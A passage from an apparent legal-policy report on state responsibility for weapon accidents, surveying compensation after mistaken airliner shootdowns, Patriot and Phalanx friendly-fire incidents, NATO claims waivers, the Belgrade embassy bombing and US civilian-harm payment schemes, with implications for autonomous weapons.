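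Article 26 may be a bigger obstacle, because it allows no excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot set it aside even by agreement. Albader argues that the principle of distinction is such a norm, citing the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court called the basic humanitarian rules "intransgressible" but expressly declined to decide whether they were peremptory. In 2022, however, the International Law Commission listed the basic rules of humanitarian law among its examples of peremptory norms.

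If the rule of distinction is both peremptory and objective, a state would be responsible even for a freak malfunction that sent its weapon into a crowd. A court might avoid that result by holding that a weapon veering off course because of a fault is not an attack on the people it hits.

### What a valid excuse leaves open

Even if a state's excuse succeeds, Article 27 requires it to comply with its obligation again as soon as the excuse no longer applies. An army that discovers a hidden fault after one accident therefore cannot use the same excuse again if it keeps flying drones with that fault.

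Article 27 also leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss". This wording neither creates a duty to pay nor provides that an excuse removes one, so Iwan-Sojka overstates it in reading it as preserving the duty to compensate. "Material loss" also leaves out moral damage such as grief, which full reparation would cover.

According to the commentary, the state relying on the excuse should agree with the affected states on whether to pay and how much. When Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning work on a joint dam project on the Danube, it acknowledged that necessity would not free it from compensating its partner. The ICJ noted this acknowledgement in 1997, though it rejected the plea. Lithuania could accept Ukraine's account of the jamming and still ask Ukraine to pay for the car, but Article 27 would not oblige Ukraine to agree.

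## What have states paid after shooting down airliners by mistake?

Most states that shot down an airliner by mistake have paid the victims' families, usually without accepting that the law required it. The governments involved negotiated the amounts, or the paying government set them alone. In the seven cases below, no international court ruled on whether the shootdown was lawful.

Mistaken shootdowns of airliners are the nearest precedent for an accident with an autonomous weapon, because air defence is already highly automated and the dead are often foreigners whose governments can claim compensation on their behalf.

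### Iran Air 655: what the system recorded and what the crew reported

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew had mistaken it for an F-14, an American-made fighter that Iran had bought before its 1979 revolution.

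The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers, display screens and missiles. Aegis recorded the radar data and many of the operators' actions. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led a Navy inquiry into the shootdown. Its report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares these recordings with the crew's accounts.

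| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots and rising |
| Transponder | Mode III, which civil aircraft use | Mode II, which only military aircraft use |
| Route | Inside its air corridor, 3 to 4 miles off the centre line | Veering into an attack position |

The military transponder signal probably came from another aircraft. An operator had placed a cursor on the airliner as it took off and left it on the plane for almost 90 seconds. The cursor moved with the plane, but the device that queried transponders stayed pointed at Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered.

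Investigators never fully explained the altitude error. A petty officer kept calling out that the plane was descending, although the console in front of him must have shown it climbing. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

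Recent experience may have led the crew to think a fighter was more likely. American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and only two to airliners. But most of the air traffic was civil. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Omani air traffic control centre in one week that July.

One officer on the *Vincennes* stood up and said the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft to be no threat.

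Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by American personnel and partly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly towards a gunfight. He concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. General George Crist, the regional commander, issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false altitude. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended cancelling the letter, and the defence secretary had it withdrawn.

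Crowe argued that the errors had probably not changed the outcome, because without the F-14 label the plane would still have counted as "unidentified assumed hostile", and it was closing on the ship without answering warnings. His point about the label is reasonable, since Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. The unanswered warnings are weaker evidence, because it was not clear which aircraft they were meant for and the pilot was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency.

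The error about the plane's altitude is the hardest to excuse. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. Crist noted that a quick look at the console in front of the officer would have shown the plane climbing. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, but that was long enough to look. If a mistake has to be reasonable to be lawful, this one was probably unlawful.

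The system's design also contributed. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and the transponder query did not follow the target automatically. Fogarty and Crowe recommended work on the displays, and the defence secretary promised changes when he released the findings, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported. A system can therefore work as specified and still make a fatal error more likely.

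### The American offer and Iran's lawsuit

Eight days after the shootdown, the White House offered ex gratia compensation to the families. It said the money would go to "families, not governments" and denied any legal liability (Reagan Library, 1988). President Reagan's spokesman said Reagan still considered the ship's actions justifiable and defensive (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The US government refused to pay Iran Air for the aircraft.

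Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice on 17 May 1989. According to the court's summary, *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, Iran complained about the shootdown, the refusal to compensate Iran and continuous interference with aviation in the Gulf. It relied mainly on the Chicago Convention and the 1971 Montreal Convention, which requires states to punish attacks on civil aircraft.

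Two months later the State Department offered $250,000 for each victim who had worked full time and $100,000 for each of the others. Iran would first have to name an acceptable intermediary to distribute the money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers Up to $250,000 for Each Death on Iran Jet* (1989). An official said the amounts were not negotiable, according to *Crash compo. offered*, a New Zealand newspaper report from the time on Papers Past.

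To fund the payments, the government turned to the Judgment Fund, a standing budget for court judgments against the United States and settlements of lawsuits. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989), William Barr, later attorney general, advised that the fund could cover them. The armed forces' own claims laws excluded claims arising from combat. Although the government publicly presented the payments as a humanitarian gesture, Barr's reasoning therefore depended on treating them as settlements of lawsuits that foreign governments had filed or were about to file. Barr also suggested that the government consider asking the families to sign releases, because a settlement with their governments might not stop them from suing.

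### The 1996 settlement

The two governments settled on 9 February 1996, more than seven years after the shootdown. The International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* records that the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims. The Spokesman-Review, an American newspaper, reported the rates as $300,000 for each victim who had earned wages and $150,000 for each who had not.

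These figures are consistent if 164 of the 248 victims were earners. At $300,000 per victim, their families would have received $49.2 million. The families of the other 84 would have received $12.6 million, at $150,000 per victim, bringing the total to $61.8 million.

Iran gained little from holding out. At the rates the United States had offered in 1989, the same victims' families would have received $49.4 million, assuming both sets of rates classified earners the same way. The settlement was 25% higher, but American consumer prices had also risen by about 25%, so in real terms the families received roughly the original offer, seven years late and without interest for the delay. The case may still have mattered, because without it the United States would have had less reason to settle with Iran at all.

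The other $70 million settled Iranian claims over frozen bank deposits, oil revenue and letters of credit, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996). Iran had brought these claims before the tribunal, which the two countries set up in 1981. The settlement documents do not support the common assumption that the $70 million paid for the aircraft. The sum included money already in disputed accounts. The United States sent $15 million of it to an account that secured the payment of American claims against Iran, and $55 million to an account in the name of Iran's central bank.

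The two governments described the deal differently. Iran's state news agency reported that $30 million was for the airliner, which American officials denied. The tribunal's three Iranian members wrote in a remark added to the award that the "greater part" of the total was evidently for the case at the ICJ. The heirs' $61.8 million is only 47% of the total, so the remark makes sense only if some of the remaining money was also for the shootdown. In the agreement, Iran gave up all claims connected with the case, but the text gives no separate sum for the aircraft, so Tehran could present the deal as payment for the plane and Washington could deny it.

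The agreement records that the United States had expressed "deep regret" over the deaths. Its main text does not admit a breach, deny liability or use the term ex gratia, but it does provide that the settlement is not a legal precedent. The annexes listed the victims and set the terms for distributing the money, but the governments apparently never published them, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). The ICJ then closed the case without deciding whether an honest mistake excuses a state that shoots down an airliner.

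### Siberia Airlines 1812

On 4 October 2001, a Siberia Airlines Tupolev flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk broke up over the Black Sea, killing all 78 people on board. Ukraine was holding an air defence exercise in Crimea that day, and its military at first denied any connection. Investigators concluded that a Ukrainian S-200, a Soviet-designed long-range missile, had brought down the plane. Ukraine's defence minister apologised and lost his job.

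An S-200 missile homes in on radar signals that a ground station bounces off its target. By the usual account, another missile had already destroyed the practice drone, and the S-200 flew on towards the airliner, which was much farther away in the same direction. The S-200 is not normally an autonomous weapon, because its crew chooses the target, but this one appears to have pursued an aircraft that nobody had chosen.

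In 2003 Ukraine agreed with Israel and Russia to pay $200,000 for each victim, or about $15.6 million in all. It paid ex gratia, without accepting legal liability. The airline sued in Kyiv for its own losses, and Ukrainian courts eventually rejected the claim.

### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

The most recent settlement concerns the Azerbaijani airliner that Russian air defences hit in December 2024 as it tried to land at Grozny. The crash killed 38 people, and 29 survived. According to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*, Azerbaijan demanded that Russia admit responsibility, punish those involved and compensate the injured and the families of the dead.

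On 15 April 2026 the two foreign ministries announced a settlement. The *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) attributes the crash to "the unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace. It says the two sides had settled the consequences, including compensation, and offers condolences to the families. It does not state the amount or who would receive it.

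The joint statement also contains no admission of legal responsibility and does not specify that the air defence system was Russian. News reports tended to add that detail. Meduza's *Russia and Azerbaijan say they have settled all issues* (2026) referred to Russia's air defence system, and JAMnews wrote that the statement had officially acknowledged a shootdown by Russian air defences. President Putin had already acknowledged the basic facts in October 2025, so the omission hid little, but it let Russia avoid saying in a joint written statement that its own forces were responsible.

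The phrase "unintended operation" in Azerbaijan's English version is also strange. If the missiles were meant for Ukrainian drones, as Putin said, the launch was intentional and only the harm to the airliner was unintended. The Russian state agency TASS translated the phrase as "an unintentional strike", which fits Putin's account better. Azerbaijan's wording could just as easily describe a malfunction.

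JAMnews considers two of Azerbaijan's three demands effectively met and the demand for punishment dropped. That is fair if an admission of responsibility means acknowledging the facts, but not if it means accepting a legal duty to pay. Azernews' *Azerbaijan, Russia resolve all issues related to AZAL plane crash, official says* (2026) reports that a Russian deputy foreign minister, Mikhail Galuzin, was asked in June 2026 whether Russia had completed all the payments. He said that the two countries had resolved everything and declined to give details, out of consideration for the bereaved. Protecting the families' privacy is a good reason not to publish individual payments, but it would not prevent the governments from publishing a total.

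### Four older shootdowns

China came closest to fully accepting responsibility. In July 1954 its fighters mistook a Cathay Pacific airliner for a military plane of the rival Nationalist government and shot it down near Hainan, killing 10 people. China apologised within days and paid Britain, which then governed Hong Kong, where the airline was based.

In July 1955, Bulgarian fighters shot down an El Al airliner that had strayed across the border, killing all 58 people on board. The Bulgarian government admitted that its pilots had been hasty and promised to punish those responsible and pay compensation. It later offered only an ex gratia payment. Israel sued at the ICJ, which held in 1959 that it had no jurisdiction. Bulgaria paid Israel a modest sum in 1963.

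In the other two cases, fighters followed an off-course airliner before firing, and the state was mistaken about the plane's purpose. In February 1973, Israeli jets shot down a Libyan Arab Airlines plane over the Sinai, which Israel occupied at the time, killing 108 people. Israel said it had feared a hostile mission and that the crew had ignored orders to land. It offered ex gratia payments within weeks, which the Los Angeles Times later reported as $30,000 per victim. The Soviet Union never paid compensation for Korean Air Lines flight 007, which it shot down in September 1983 and described as an American spy flight.

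| Flight | Deaths | Stated cause | Sum | Time to payment | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cathay Pacific (1954) | 10 | Mistaken for a Nationalist military plane | About £367,000 | Under a year | Error admitted, with an apology |
| El Al 402 (1955) | 58 | Off course; pilots fired too hastily | About $195,000 to Israel | About 8 years | Error admitted, then ex gratia payment |
| Libyan Arab Airlines 114 (1973) | 108 | Off course; feared hostile mission | $30,000 per victim | Offer within weeks | No legal liability |
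| Korean Air Lines 007 (1983) | 269 | Alleged spy flight | None | No payment | None |
| Iran Air 655 (1988) | 290 | Mistaken for an F-14 | $61.8 million for 248 Iranian victims | 7.6 years | Regret, but no legal liability |
| Siberia Airlines 1812 (2001) | 78 | Stray missile from an exercise | $200,000 per victim | About 2 years to the agreements | No legal liability |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 (2024) | 38 | "Unintended operation" of an air defence system | Not public | 1.3 years to the settlement | Facts acknowledged, but no legal liability |

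The table leaves out MH17 and PS752, which governments have taken to international bodies.

### Do payments without admission show that honest mistakes are lawful?

Marko Milanovic has argued that if states pay for honest and reasonable mistakes only ex gratia, they must think such mistakes are lawful under humanitarian law. Pacholska agrees that such mistakes are lawful but calls the argument feeble, because states also pay ex gratia for many obvious violations. One of her examples is the hospital in Kunduz, where the United States made ex gratia payments although its own investigators had found breaches of the law of armed conflict.

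Pacholska is right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose states avoid any admission in 90% of their payments for lawful accidents and 85% of their payments for unlawful ones. If someone initially thinks a shootdown is equally likely to be lawful or unlawful, learning that the state paid without an admission should raise their estimate of the probability that it was lawful only from 50% to about 51% (90 divided by 175). The true percentages are unknown, but governments have reasons to avoid an admission in either case. An admission could encourage further claims, expose officers to prosecution and commit the government to paying in full next time.

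After shooting down the Siberia Airlines plane, Ukraine paid on the same terms that the United States had offered Iran. But Ukraine was not attacking anyone when it fired the missile, so it could not have relied on a rule that excuses reasonable mistakes in targeting. Those terms therefore do not show which rule, if any, a government thinks protected it.

Iran Air 655 is also a poor example of a reasonable mistake. Pacholska lists it, with MH17 and PS752, among the clearest cases of an attack on civilians combined with an apparent failure to take precautions. If that is right, the payment for it cannot show how states regard mistakes by careful crews.

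The argument also relies only on evidence from the states that paid. A customary rule needs general acceptance, and the governments that received the money did not concede that the shootdowns were lawful. Iran alleged a breach for almost seven years and then settled on terms that created no precedent. The Soviet refusal to pay does not show that shooting down flight 007 was lawful either. Many states thought it was unlawful, and the following year they adopted Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention.

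Governments' statements about the law are better evidence of what it requires than their payments are. A White House paper on the 1988 offer, published by the Reagan Library (2024), set out three principles: a state owes nothing for harm incidental to the lawful use of force, must pay if the use of force was unlawful or grossly negligent, and may pay ex gratia whether or not it is liable.

This gives some support to the view that states have no duty to pay for careful mistakes, because the United States was claiming that the law itself requires fault. But the United States wrote it while defending its own conduct. The first principle also fits flight 655 badly, because the passengers' plane was the target and they were not bystanders to an attack on something else.

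### What this record suggests for an autonomous shootdown

A state whose autonomous air defence battery shot down a foreign airliner would probably pay the victims' families eventually. Six of the seven states covered here did, though the cases are too few and too varied to support a precise estimate. The state's relations with the victims' government would probably affect how quickly it paid. Russia and Azerbaijan settled in under 16 months and presented the deal as a way to strengthen what they called allied relations, while Iran and the United States took more than seven years. Israel's quick offer of payment after it shot down a Libyan airliner is an exception.

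The payments would probably follow a flat rate or a simple scale, and the airline might receive nothing for its aircraft. The state would express regret without accepting a duty to pay. It could reuse the April 2026 wording, "unintended operation", which would suit an autonomous weapon even better than it suited the missiles near Grozny. The phrase could cover a malfunction, a misidentification or misaligned behaviour, and it does not mention anyone who built, tested or switched on the system.

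The state's first account of the accident may well be wrong. Crowe initially told reporters that flight 655 had been diving outside its normal corridor at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at between 400 and 475, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. Recordings showed that the crew had misremembered what happened. Such recordings would matter even more after an autonomous attack, when there might be no human witness to the decision, but the state would control them. The Navy published its report on flight 655, but censors removed most of the section on the rules for opening fire. An autonomous weapon's equivalent rules would include the confidence threshold at which it fires, which governments would probably also keep secret.

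The US Navy could blame stress and human error rather than the machine, and then excuse the people involved because of the pressure they were under. A state would find this defence much harder to repeat if nobody had approved the shot. A finding that the system had functioned as designed would direct attention to the people who designed it, tested it and chose where to use it. If the state claimed a malfunction instead, it would have to explain why it was still using other batteries of the same type.

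An autonomous system might not have fired at flight 655, because it would have used the correct altitude and stress would not have distorted its data. But its designers might have programmed it to treat as hostile any aircraft that took off from a military airfield, flew towards the ship and ignored warnings. Under that rule, the system would have fired at flight 655 and at any later airliner that met the same conditions.

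A payment alone would not prevent a repeat of the accident. Neither the main text of the 1996 agreement nor the 2026 statement requires the paying state to change its weapons or procedures. The Navy's plans to improve the Aegis displays came from its own inquiry. A government negotiating after an autonomous shootdown would have good reason to ask not only for money but also for corrected software, or at least limits on automatic fire near civil air routes.

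## What happens when the harm falls on allies, embassies or neutral countries?

When an autonomous weapon destroys an ally's aircraft, the ally will probably receive an apology and an investigation but no money. Allies often agree in advance not to claim compensation from each other for military losses, and the law of war has few rules about firing on an ally by mistake. Countries outside such agreements can claim, but what they receive depends heavily on what the two governments want from each other.

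### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. A psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that it was one of the first American systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

The first was a British Tornado, which a battery in Kuwait shot down on 23 March 2003 as it descended towards its base, killing both crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The British board of inquiry thought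 the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq.

The electronic check that should have protected the aircraft failed in both the Tornado and the missile battery. A Patriot battery can send a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted query, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery did not have the codes loaded for a simpler, unencrypted query.

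The crew had about one minute to decide. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed, but the US Army trained Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system. The battery also had a poor picture of the airspace. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. (The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that it chose its own targets.)

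American investigators blamed the Tornado's transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that they found no negligence and concluded that the crew that shot down the jet had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but thought the rules were too weak. Both findings can be right, but the British one matters more for state responsibility because the state also produced the rules and the software's criteria.

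On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and soldiers had violated launch procedures, but the military's published summary did not explain how the procedures were violated. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready without intending to fire, and the battery then fired by itself because it was in automatic mode. If so, this accident is more like one caused by a fully autonomous weapon than the Tornado accident is.

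The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements in the 2003 Iraq war, which is consistent with engagements of two friendly aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and recommended giving operators more control. It also said the encrypted identification system's poor performance was no surprise, since many exercises had shown it before the war. An Army briefing from 2003 had already advised crews to run the Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

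The loss of the F/A-18 led to no international claim because only one state was involved. Britain could have made a claim over the Tornado, but there is no public sign that it did or that the United States paid.

### The *Yugiri* and the towed target

Japan's accident with the Phalanx gun in June 1996 ended in a similar way. The Phalanx picks out targets by how they move, and the version on the *Yugiri* lacked the cameras that later let crews identify aircraft by sight. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, an American A-6 was towing a target past the ship at 340 knots when the gun fired on the plane at 50 rounds a second.

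A Japanese navy official first suggested a mechanical problem (Associated Press, *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter*, 1996). Japan's Defense Agency later blamed the gunnery officer, who had ordered the gun to fire before anyone confirmed the plane's position, and the captain, who had not noticed the mistake (The Virginian-Pilot, *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, 1996).

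The officer's share of the blame depends partly on the length of the tow cable, which the two countries disputed. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the plane. At 340 knots, it would have reached any point about 23 seconds after the plane, so the officer had time to wait. A Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long, which would have made the gap just over half a second. No officer could have timed an order that finely, so the fault would then have been mainly in the design of the exercise.

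President Clinton accepted Japan's apology, and a Japanese vice admiral apologised in person to the pilot's wife, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Pilot's Wife Gets Japanese Apology*. Accounts of the accident mention no payment for the aircraft.

### How allies waive their claims

The best-known waivers are in the NATO Status of Forces Agreement of 1951, which governs one member's forces on another's territory. Under Article VIII, each member waives its claims for damage to property that its armed services use in two cases. The first is when another member's personnel caused the damage on NATO duties. The second is when the damage arose from the use of another member's vehicle, ship or aircraft, and either that craft or the damaged property was in use for NATO. Each member also waives its claims for the death or injury of its service members on duty. Neither waiver has an exception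 for carelessness.

If an American battery in Poland shot down a British jet on a NATO patrol, Britain would probably have no claim for the jet and certainly none for the crew. The families also couldn't rely on the usual diplomatic claim, because that claim belongs to their government.

The property waiver covers some autonomous weapons more clearly than others. It covers damage from a drone, which is an aircraft, no matter who or what chose the target. A fixed gun on the ground is not a vehicle, ship or aircraft, so the waiver applies only if a member of the armed services "caused" the damage. An ally could argue that the software caused it, but this would weaken its own case that the strike was the other state's act. The waiver for deaths and injuries applies whatever the cause, so an ally could not use that argument to avoid it.

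Civilians in the host country are better off because they can claim from their own government, under the same rules as if its own forces had harmed them, without having to prove a breach of international law. If one visiting force alone was responsible, its government reimburses the host for 75% of the award. If nobody can tell whose forces caused the damage, the governments concerned share the cost equally, except that a host whose forces were not involved pays half as much as each of the others. In that case, two visiting governments would each pay 40% and the host 20%. This rule could be very useful if one country supplied the target data and another the drone.

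The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement regarding the Status of Forces of Parties to the North Atlantic* (1955) defines a "force" as personnel on another member's territory "in the North Atlantic Treaty area". Article XX normally confines the agreement to members' metropolitan territory, so it did not apply to the Tornado in Kuwait. In hostilities to which the North Atlantic Treaty applies, Article XV removes war damage from the civilian claims scheme but leaves the waivers for military losses in place. Jody Prescott notes in Fleck's *The Handbook of the Law of Visiting Forces* (2018) that states have traditionally not paid for combat damage in countries that host their forces.

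The Partnership for Peace agreement extends NATO's terms, including the waivers, to partner countries (published in Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list, 1995). A protocol extends the waivers to allied headquarters (reproduced by MGEOMETOC COE, a NATO-accredited centre), which would matter if a headquarters ran the software for several countries' batteries. The 1960 agreement on American forces in Japan contains similar waivers, but it is uncertain whether they covered an exercise 1,600 miles west of Hawaii.

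Even without a waiver, Britain would have had trouble naming a rule that the United States broke by shooting down the Tornado. The duties to verify targets and take precautions mainly protect civilians, and the ban on force between states does not easily fit a mistake between partners. Britain would also have needed American evidence. The Ministry of Defence praised the US Army's openness, but the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* recorded that difficulty getting compatible technical data from the United States had contributed to delay.

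### Kuwait and the American F-15s

On the night of 1 March 2026, American time, Kuwait mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, said Kuwaiti air defences fired during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

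An automated weapon probably did not cause this shootdown. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that people familiar with the incident believed at least one Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles. The Wall Street Journal's sources said a single fighter had shot down all three jets, a claim Janes described as uncorroborated.

CENTCOM thanked Kuwait for its support and did not mention compensation. The 1991 defence agreement between the United States and Kuwait is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains a waiver.

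On 4 December 2026 the United States lost an F-16 to another American aircraft, which raised no claim between states. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that two days later the Pentagon replaced the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", including for attacks on allied forces.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The United States paid compensation after it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The satellite-guided bombs hit the coordinates the crew had received, but the coordinates were wrong. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress in July 1999 that intelligence officers had the street address of the procurement office they meant to hit and had estimated its location from the numbering on parallel streets. Databases that should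 have revealed the error still listed the embassy at an address it had left three years earlier. An autonomous weapon with the same coordinates and databases could easily have made the same mistake.

The United States and China settled payment for the casualties and the property damage separately. On 30 July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured. It made the payment voluntarily and admitted no liability. On 16 December it agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy building, more than six times the amount for the casualties. The same day, China agreed to pay about $2.9 million for damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings in China.

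China never accepted that the bombing was a mistake, and neither settlement required it to. The United States had refused to pay for the Iran Air aircraft it shot down in 1988, so it probably paid for the embassy both because it wanted good relations with Beijing and because diplomatic premises have a special legal status. The two countries agreed terms for China's entry into the World Trade Organization in November 1999, between the two settlements.

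### Missiles that crossed a border

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, which flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing near the town of Mian Channu. It damaged some property but hurt nobody. Two days later India called the accident "deeply regrettable". Pakistan demanded a joint investigation, but India held its own and dismissed three officers as a result. The Indian government later told a court that the accident had cost it 240 million rupees, about $3 million. India is not publicly known to have paid Pakistan anything.

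Pakistan had a fairly strong legal claim, because a missile can violate a country's sovereignty without causing damage. But with so little damage, the main remedies would have been an apology and credible assurances that it would not happen again. Pakistan called the outcome of India's inquiry unsatisfactory.

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the border. Polish and NATO leaders soon concluded it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile, and Polish experts later agreed. Ukraine's president initially denied this. NATO's secretary general said Russia bore ultimate responsibility because it had started the war. That is a reasonable political judgement, but if Ukrainian soldiers fired the missile, the launch was still Ukraine's act. There is no public record of Ukraine paying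 the families.

Poland and Ukraine both belong to the Partnership for Peace agreement, but its claims scheme would not have applied, because it covers harm caused by forces while they are in another country and a Ukrainian crew firing from Ukraine was in its own. The scheme covers a Polish villager injured by an American missile during an exercise in Poland, but not one injured by a missile fired from across the border. For the same reason, it would usually not cover harm from an autonomous drone that strays into a neighbouring country, whether through jamming or its own error.

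Switzerland, which was neutral in the Second World War, fared much better. American bombers mistook the Swiss town of Schaffhausen for a German target on 1 April 1944 and killed 40 people. The United States paid $4 million that year, and in 1949 it agreed to pay 62 million Swiss francs, then about $14 million, as a final settlement for its bombing of Switzerland.

### What decided whether anyone paid

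Japan, India and Kuwait all acknowledged their forces' mistakes but apparently paid nothing. The United States did pay China, but denied that it had to.

Diplomatic interest explains more, but it can either encourage or discourage compensation. The United States wanted to repair its relations with China, and paying helped. India and Pakistan had little goodwill to protect. Poland was arming Ukraine against Russia and had good reason not to press a claim, so a close relationship can deter a state from seeking compensation even where no waiver applies.

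Public attention to the victims also helped China. The dead in Belgrade were journalists whom the Chinese press mourned by name, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings. The two men killed in Przewodów were also well known to the public, but their families apparently received nothing from Ukraine. When the victims are military aircrew, the public expects the victims' own government to support the families, which reduces pressure on the ally that fired.

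Allies could settle some of this before an accident. A country that hosts or trains alongside another's autonomous weapons could ask for an exception to the waiver when no person approved the target. The weapons' owner would probably resist, because it would then have to compensate its allies for damage its software caused. A right to the weapon's data in a usable format would be easier to obtain, and would have helped British investigators in 2003.

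## What do civilians harmed in war zones receive?

Most civilians whom an army harms by mistake probably receive nothing. Those who are paid usually get a few thousand dollars, which the army treats as a gesture of sympathy. The families of airline passengers often have a government to negotiate for them, whereas a family in a war zone may depend on the army that harmed it to investigate, admit that it fired the weapon, and choose to pay. People chose the targets in the best-known cases, as far as the public record shows, but governments would probably use the same schemes for victims of autonomous weapons.

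### The Foreign Claims Act

The United States has the best-documented system. Under the Foreign Claims Act of 1942, military claims commissions can pay people abroad for deaths, injuries and property damage that American forces cause outside combat. A typical claim might follow an army lorry knocking down a farmer's wall. Claimants have two years to apply. The Act allows awards of up to $100,000, or more with higher approval.

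The Act does not cover harm that results directly or indirectly from combat by American forces. In one case from army files that the American Civil Liberties Union published in 2007, American forces killed a fisherman in Tikrit, Iraq, after he held up a fish to show that he was harmless. The army classed the shooting as combat and paid nothing for his death, but it gave his family $3,500 for the loss of his boat, net and mobile phone.

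One exception that could matter for autonomous weapons allows a commission to pay for an accident or malfunction in the operation of a military aircraft, including its weapons, if the accident is only indirectly related to combat and happens while the aircraft is preparing for, flying to or returning from a combat mission. A homeowner could probably claim if a drone's engine failed on the way to the front and the drone fell on the house, but could not claim if the drone reached the front and mistook the house for a command post. A government that blames a malfunction to escape responsibility under international law might therefore strengthen a victim's claim under its own statute. The exception would not help the victims of a gun on the ground, and it is unclear whether a drone that is itself the munition counts as an aircraft.

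### Condolence payments and section 1213

American commanders can make small ex gratia payments, called condolence payments, to civilians injured during combat or to the families of those killed. In the early years of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, commanders could normally pay up to $2,500 for a death.

Congress replaced that arrangement with section 1213 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2020. The *Reference Guide* from the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) says that section 1213 authorises $3 million per calendar year for ex gratia payments anywhere in the world. The section also covers harm caused by coalitions that include the United States and by forces that support them.

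A family can ask for a payment but has no right to one. The Defense Department's interim rules of June 2020 let an authorised commander decide whether to offer a payment and require the commander to document the circumstances. When Congress passed it, section 1213 also required the local commander to find that the recipient was friendly to the United States.

The department has used this authority very little. It made at least 65 condolence payments in 2019, before the new rules (The Intercept, 2020). It then made none in 2020, one in 2021 and none in 2022, according to Just Security's *For Another Year, DoD Fails to Make Condolence Payments*. It could have spent $9 million over those three years, and CIVIC (2024) noted that survivors had made numerous requests.

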